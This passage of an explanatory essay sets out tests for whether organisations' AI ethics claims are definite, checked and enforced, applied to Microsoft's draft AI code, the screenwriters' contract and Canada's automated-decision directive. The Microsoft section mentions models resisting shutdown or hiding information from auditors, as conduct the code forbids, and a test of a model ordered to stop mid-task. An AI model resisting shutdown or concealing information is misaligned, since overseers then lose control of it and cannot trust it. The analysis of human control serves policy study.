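6. Can the author change the promise alone? Google's list of AI applications it would not pursue lasted almost seven years, until Google deleted it.
7. Has keeping it ever cost anything? A promise that has never been inconvenient is weak evidence of what the organisation will do when it is.

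A company with good answers to six questions but none to the second has still promised nothing definite, so the answers can't be added up into a score. A bad answer doesn't always mean a company has broken a promise. If the company that sells hiring software claims only to test every release for bias, giving job applicants no say doesn't contradict that claim. It would contradict an advertisement for software that "applicants control".

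### Three verdicts

After asking the questions, an outsider can reach one of three critical verdicts on a claim.

- It is unspecified if the organisation has not said what would count as a breach. "People are at the heart of every decision" belongs here.
- It is unverified if it is definite but outsiders lack good evidence either way, such as "we test every release for bias" from a company that publishes no results.
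- It is contradicted by conduct if the organisation has done something the claim rules out. A release log showing that half the releases went out untested would establish this.

Only the third verdict supports a firm charge of ethics-washing, because it alone rests on evidence that a company's conduct did not match its words. Even then, one missed test in 400 releases would be a poor basis for the charge. The other two verdicts still justify criticism. An outsider can tell a company that its claim is too vague to rely on, or ask to see its records.

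Each verdict applies to one claim, so a company can receive all three for different claims. A verdict can also change if the claim does. If the hiring company replaced its slogan with a definite promise, the claim would move from unspecified to unverified. That would be progress, even though it would be easier to show that the company had broken its promise.

### Three cases compared

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models has an ethical label. The US screenwriters' union contract has no such label, but its rules on AI bind the studios. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a rule the federal government imposes on its own departments.

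| Question | Microsoft's draft code | Screenwriters' contract | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Microsoft's own MAI models | The companies that signed | Federal departments |
| To what act? | Models accept shutdown and stop at agreed points | Companies disclose AI-generated material and never require writers to use AI | Departments publish an impact assessment before using a system |
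| What can affected people decide or refuse? | Nothing, though anyone could comment | Writers can refuse to use AI | They can challenge a decision but can't refuse the system |
| Who checks? | Unspecified | The union | Mostly the departments themselves |
| What follows a breach? | Unspecified | Arbitration | Whatever the Treasury Board considers appropriate |
| Can the author change it alone? | Yes | No, until May 2030 | Yes |
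| Has keeping it cost anything? | Not yet | Unverified | Unverified |

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's MAI models, published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and aims to keep humans in meaningful control of very advanced AI. In an interview with Reuters, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the division, called it a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

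The website that hosts Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* also carries the slogan "We make responsible AI to empower people's lives." On its own, the slogan is unspecified. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), a close reading for the consultancy Future Prep, explains that the code is much more definite. Models must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide information from human auditors. A model that works autonomously must have an agreed stopping point and may not continue past it without new authorisation. If a model can finish a task only by meaningfully violating the code, it must fail the task. A tester could check much of this by giving a model a long job, ordering it to stop halfway and watching what it does.

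It is less clear who must act if a model violates the code. The code describes how models should behave, but a regulator can't hold a model to account or fine it. Someone at Microsoft would have to fix or withdraw the model, and the clauses Hennis describes don't identify that person or set a deadline. Microsoft calls the code a "north star" rather than a guarantee of how its models perform now. The code also doesn't change legal or contractual obligations.

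The code doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts, so its scope is narrower than a customer might assume. In GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, it applies to the one built-in MAI model but not to the rest of the product. Hennis advises buyers to ask which model each feature uses.

The code ranks above the policies of "operators", the organisations that build products on MAI models, and operators' policies rank above users' preferences. If the hiring company built its software on an MAI model, it would be the operator and the recruiters would be the users. The applicants would have no place in this order, which gives the human control promised in the code to Microsoft and its customers. Applicants could have commented during the six-week period that Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) calls a "public consultation", but Microsoft decides which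 comments to adopt, so this counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

It would be premature to accuse Microsoft of ethics-washing, because the company says it does not yet train models on the draft. It says a revised version, due towards the end of 2026, will guide development from 2027. The promised behaviour is therefore unverified, and a model that resisted shutdown today would mainly show that Microsoft still had work to do. The clause about failing tasks will be the best one to watch, because Microsoft may lose sales by following it if MAI models refuse jobs that competitors' models complete. In the meantime, Hennis advises treating the code as evidence rather than as a control.

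### The screenwriters' contract

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents US film and television writers, won its first contract terms on AI in 2023, in a deal that ended a 148-day strike (DLA Piper, 2023). Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned* reposted the guild's summary, but the headline is wrong. The contract lets studios use AI, though they can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit. Studios must tell a writer if material they give her came from AI. She may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require her to.

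The guild and the studios agreed on a successor contract in April 2026 after about three weeks of talks, according to Fortune (2026). WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* confirms that it keeps all the 2023 protections. The full text (WGA, 2026) names the companies it binds, including 20th Century Studios and Amazon Studios.

An individual writer therefore has a decision right over her own use of AI, and guild members had to ratify the contract before it could take effect. But the guild can't veto a studio's use of AI or its sale of scripts as training data. Under a clause new in 2026, a studio that licenses scripts to an AI developer for training must notify the guild in writing and, if the guild asks, meet to discuss the licence, including payment, "if any". A studio that has met these requirements can go ahead even if the guild objects.

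The duty to notify also has gaps. It applies only if the studio receives compensation, the developer is not affiliated with the studio, and the resulting system is public-facing and commercially available. A studio that trained a private tool on its own scripts would not have to notify the guild under this clause. Amazon Studios apparently wouldn't have to either if it passed scripts to the part of Amazon that develops AI. The contract can't bind an AI developer that never signed it and copies scripts without a licence.

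The contract does better on checking and enforcement. If asked, each company must meet the guild at least twice a year to review its current and planned uses of generative AI. The guild also keeps its right under US labour law to seek information it needs to enforce the AI terms. It can take disputes to arbitration, and the two sides have agreed on a list of arbitrators. Neither side can rewrite the terms alone before the contract expires on 1 May 2030. That protects writers from a sudden withdrawal of the terms, but it also means gaps in the 2026 wording may last four years in a fast-changing field.

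The strike that won the promise was expensive for both sides, but the seventh question is about the cost of keeping that promise, such as a studio paying a writer in full when an AI draft would have let it pay her less. Whether any studio has done this is unverified. Outsiders will find it hard to learn because the meetings are confidential, but the guild, which most needs to know, is in a better position to find out.

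The studios bound themselves to more than most companies with AI principles do, without calling any of it ethical. Their contract shows that safeguards can exist without an ethical label, though one contract can't show that the two generally occur separately.

### Canada's directive

Canada introduced its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in March 2019 with a press release, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, sets management rules for federal departments. Here, "responsible use" came with specific duties. Under the 2024 text of the Secretariat's directive, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it puts an automated decision system into production. It must also review the assessment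 on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The assessment is a questionnaire that sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as review by outside experts and, at the top two levels, a human who makes the final decision. Departments must also notify people before an automated decision and tell them how to challenge it.

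The directive is broader than New York City's law on hiring software. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also applies to partly automated decisions. Its examples include assessing benefit applications and appointing people to public-service jobs. A department therefore can't avoid the directive just by having an official confirm what the software recommends.

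The weaknesses are in verification and enforcement. Each department fills in its own questionnaire, and a department that underestimates a system's impact also reduces its own duties. The Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure that it considers appropriate and that the law on financial administration allows. A benefit claimant can't tell from this what will happen if a department skips the assessment. She can challenge the decision in her own case, but she can't opt out of having the system handle it.

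The Treasury Board can also amend the directive without a vote in Parliament, but it does so through periodic reviews, so officials would at least have to weaken the rule in public. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists peer review, explanations and the timing of published assessments among the issues. The Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* set out a consultation for the fourth review that ran until January 2025.

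Whether departments generally obey the directive is unverified. They publish their assessments, but a list of completed assessments doesn't reveal how many are missing. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario published a register of 303 automated tools, almost all of them federal. That was far more than the number of published assessments, but many of the tools may not have needed one, for example because they answered general enquiries or made no decisions about individuals. A missing assessment therefore doesn't prove a breach, a problem that Wright and colleagues called "null compliance" in New York. An outsider could reach a firmer verdict on a particular system by showing that it helps decide benefit claims and that the department never published an assessment for it.

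### How the test can go wrong

The questions are hardest for young and small organisations to satisfy. A start-up with three employees can't afford an outside auditor, and it has had no time to give anything up for a promise it made last month. An outsider who counted these as failures would favour large companies with compliance departments. But even a start-up can write down who will test each release and what result would stop it, so its size doesn't excuse a vague promise. For a new promise, the fair answer to the seventh question is "not yet", as it is for Microsoft.

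The test can also miss a team that is sincerely careful but writes little down. In some teams, any engineer can stop a release by raising a doubt at lunch, and everyone would think it odd to make this a written rule. Such a team might do more for job applicants than a company with a 37-page code. An outsider who reads only documents would be right to call the team's claim to be careful unspecified, but shouldn't treat that as a judgement of the team. Interviews with current and former staff would help, as would a record of releases that the team delayed. The outsider should still ask whether the habit would survive new management, because an unwritten rule is even easier to drop than a written one.

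Once companies know the questions, they can prepare for them. A company could announce a penalty that it will never have to pay, or appoint a friendly panel and give it a veto over trivial matters. It could also cancel a product that was already losing money and claim to have done so on principle. Outsiders can make this harder by asking about events rather than policies. For example, they can ask when the panel last refused something and what the company did next, instead of asking whether it has a panel. They can also put the same question to the people the promise is supposed to protect.

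Not all such preparation is bad. If the hiring company gave applicants a real veto only to do well on the third question, the applicants would still have the veto.

A company could also pass all seven questions with a promise that hardly matters. For example, it might require its head of testing to check that the software displays applicants' names correctly, with outside inspection and heavy penalties. The questions measure how firm a promise is, so an outsider has to judge separately whether it addresses the harm people worry about.

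### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

A false accusation of ethics-washing harms a company that kept its word, along with any staff who worked to keep it. It may also lead other companies to promise less, and readers who see the accusation fail may take the next one less seriously. A real case that goes unnoticed mostly harms people who trusted the claim or never saw it, such as rejected applicants.

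Suppose an outsider puts the probability that a company is ethics-washing at *p*. A false accusation would do harm *F*, and a missed case would do harm *M*. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from accusing the company and *pM* from staying silent, so accusing is better only if *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a false accusation does three times as much harm as a missed case, the outsider should be more than 75% sure before accusing the company.

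Poor answers to the seven questions may not raise her estimate to 75%. Suppose 30 of 100 companies are ethics-washing, and 24 of those 30 give poor answers, as do 14 of the 70 honest ones. A company with poor answers then has a 63% chance of being an ethics-washer (24 out of 38), about twice the 30% she started with. Nobody has measured how often the questions give the wrong result, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

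The balance changes when *M* is large. If software wrongly suspends thousands of families' housing benefits, missing the problem could do more harm than embarrassing an honest vendor, and an accusation might then be justified at 25% under the same formula. But the formula compares only accusation and silence, and the outsider usually has other options. She can ask the vendor for its test results, which takes an honest vendor little effort, so a small suspicion justifies asking. A city about to buy the software can also refuse to sign until an independent tester has examined it. The city doesn't need to prove that the vendor broke its word, because the lack of verification is reason enough not to rely on the vendor's claim.
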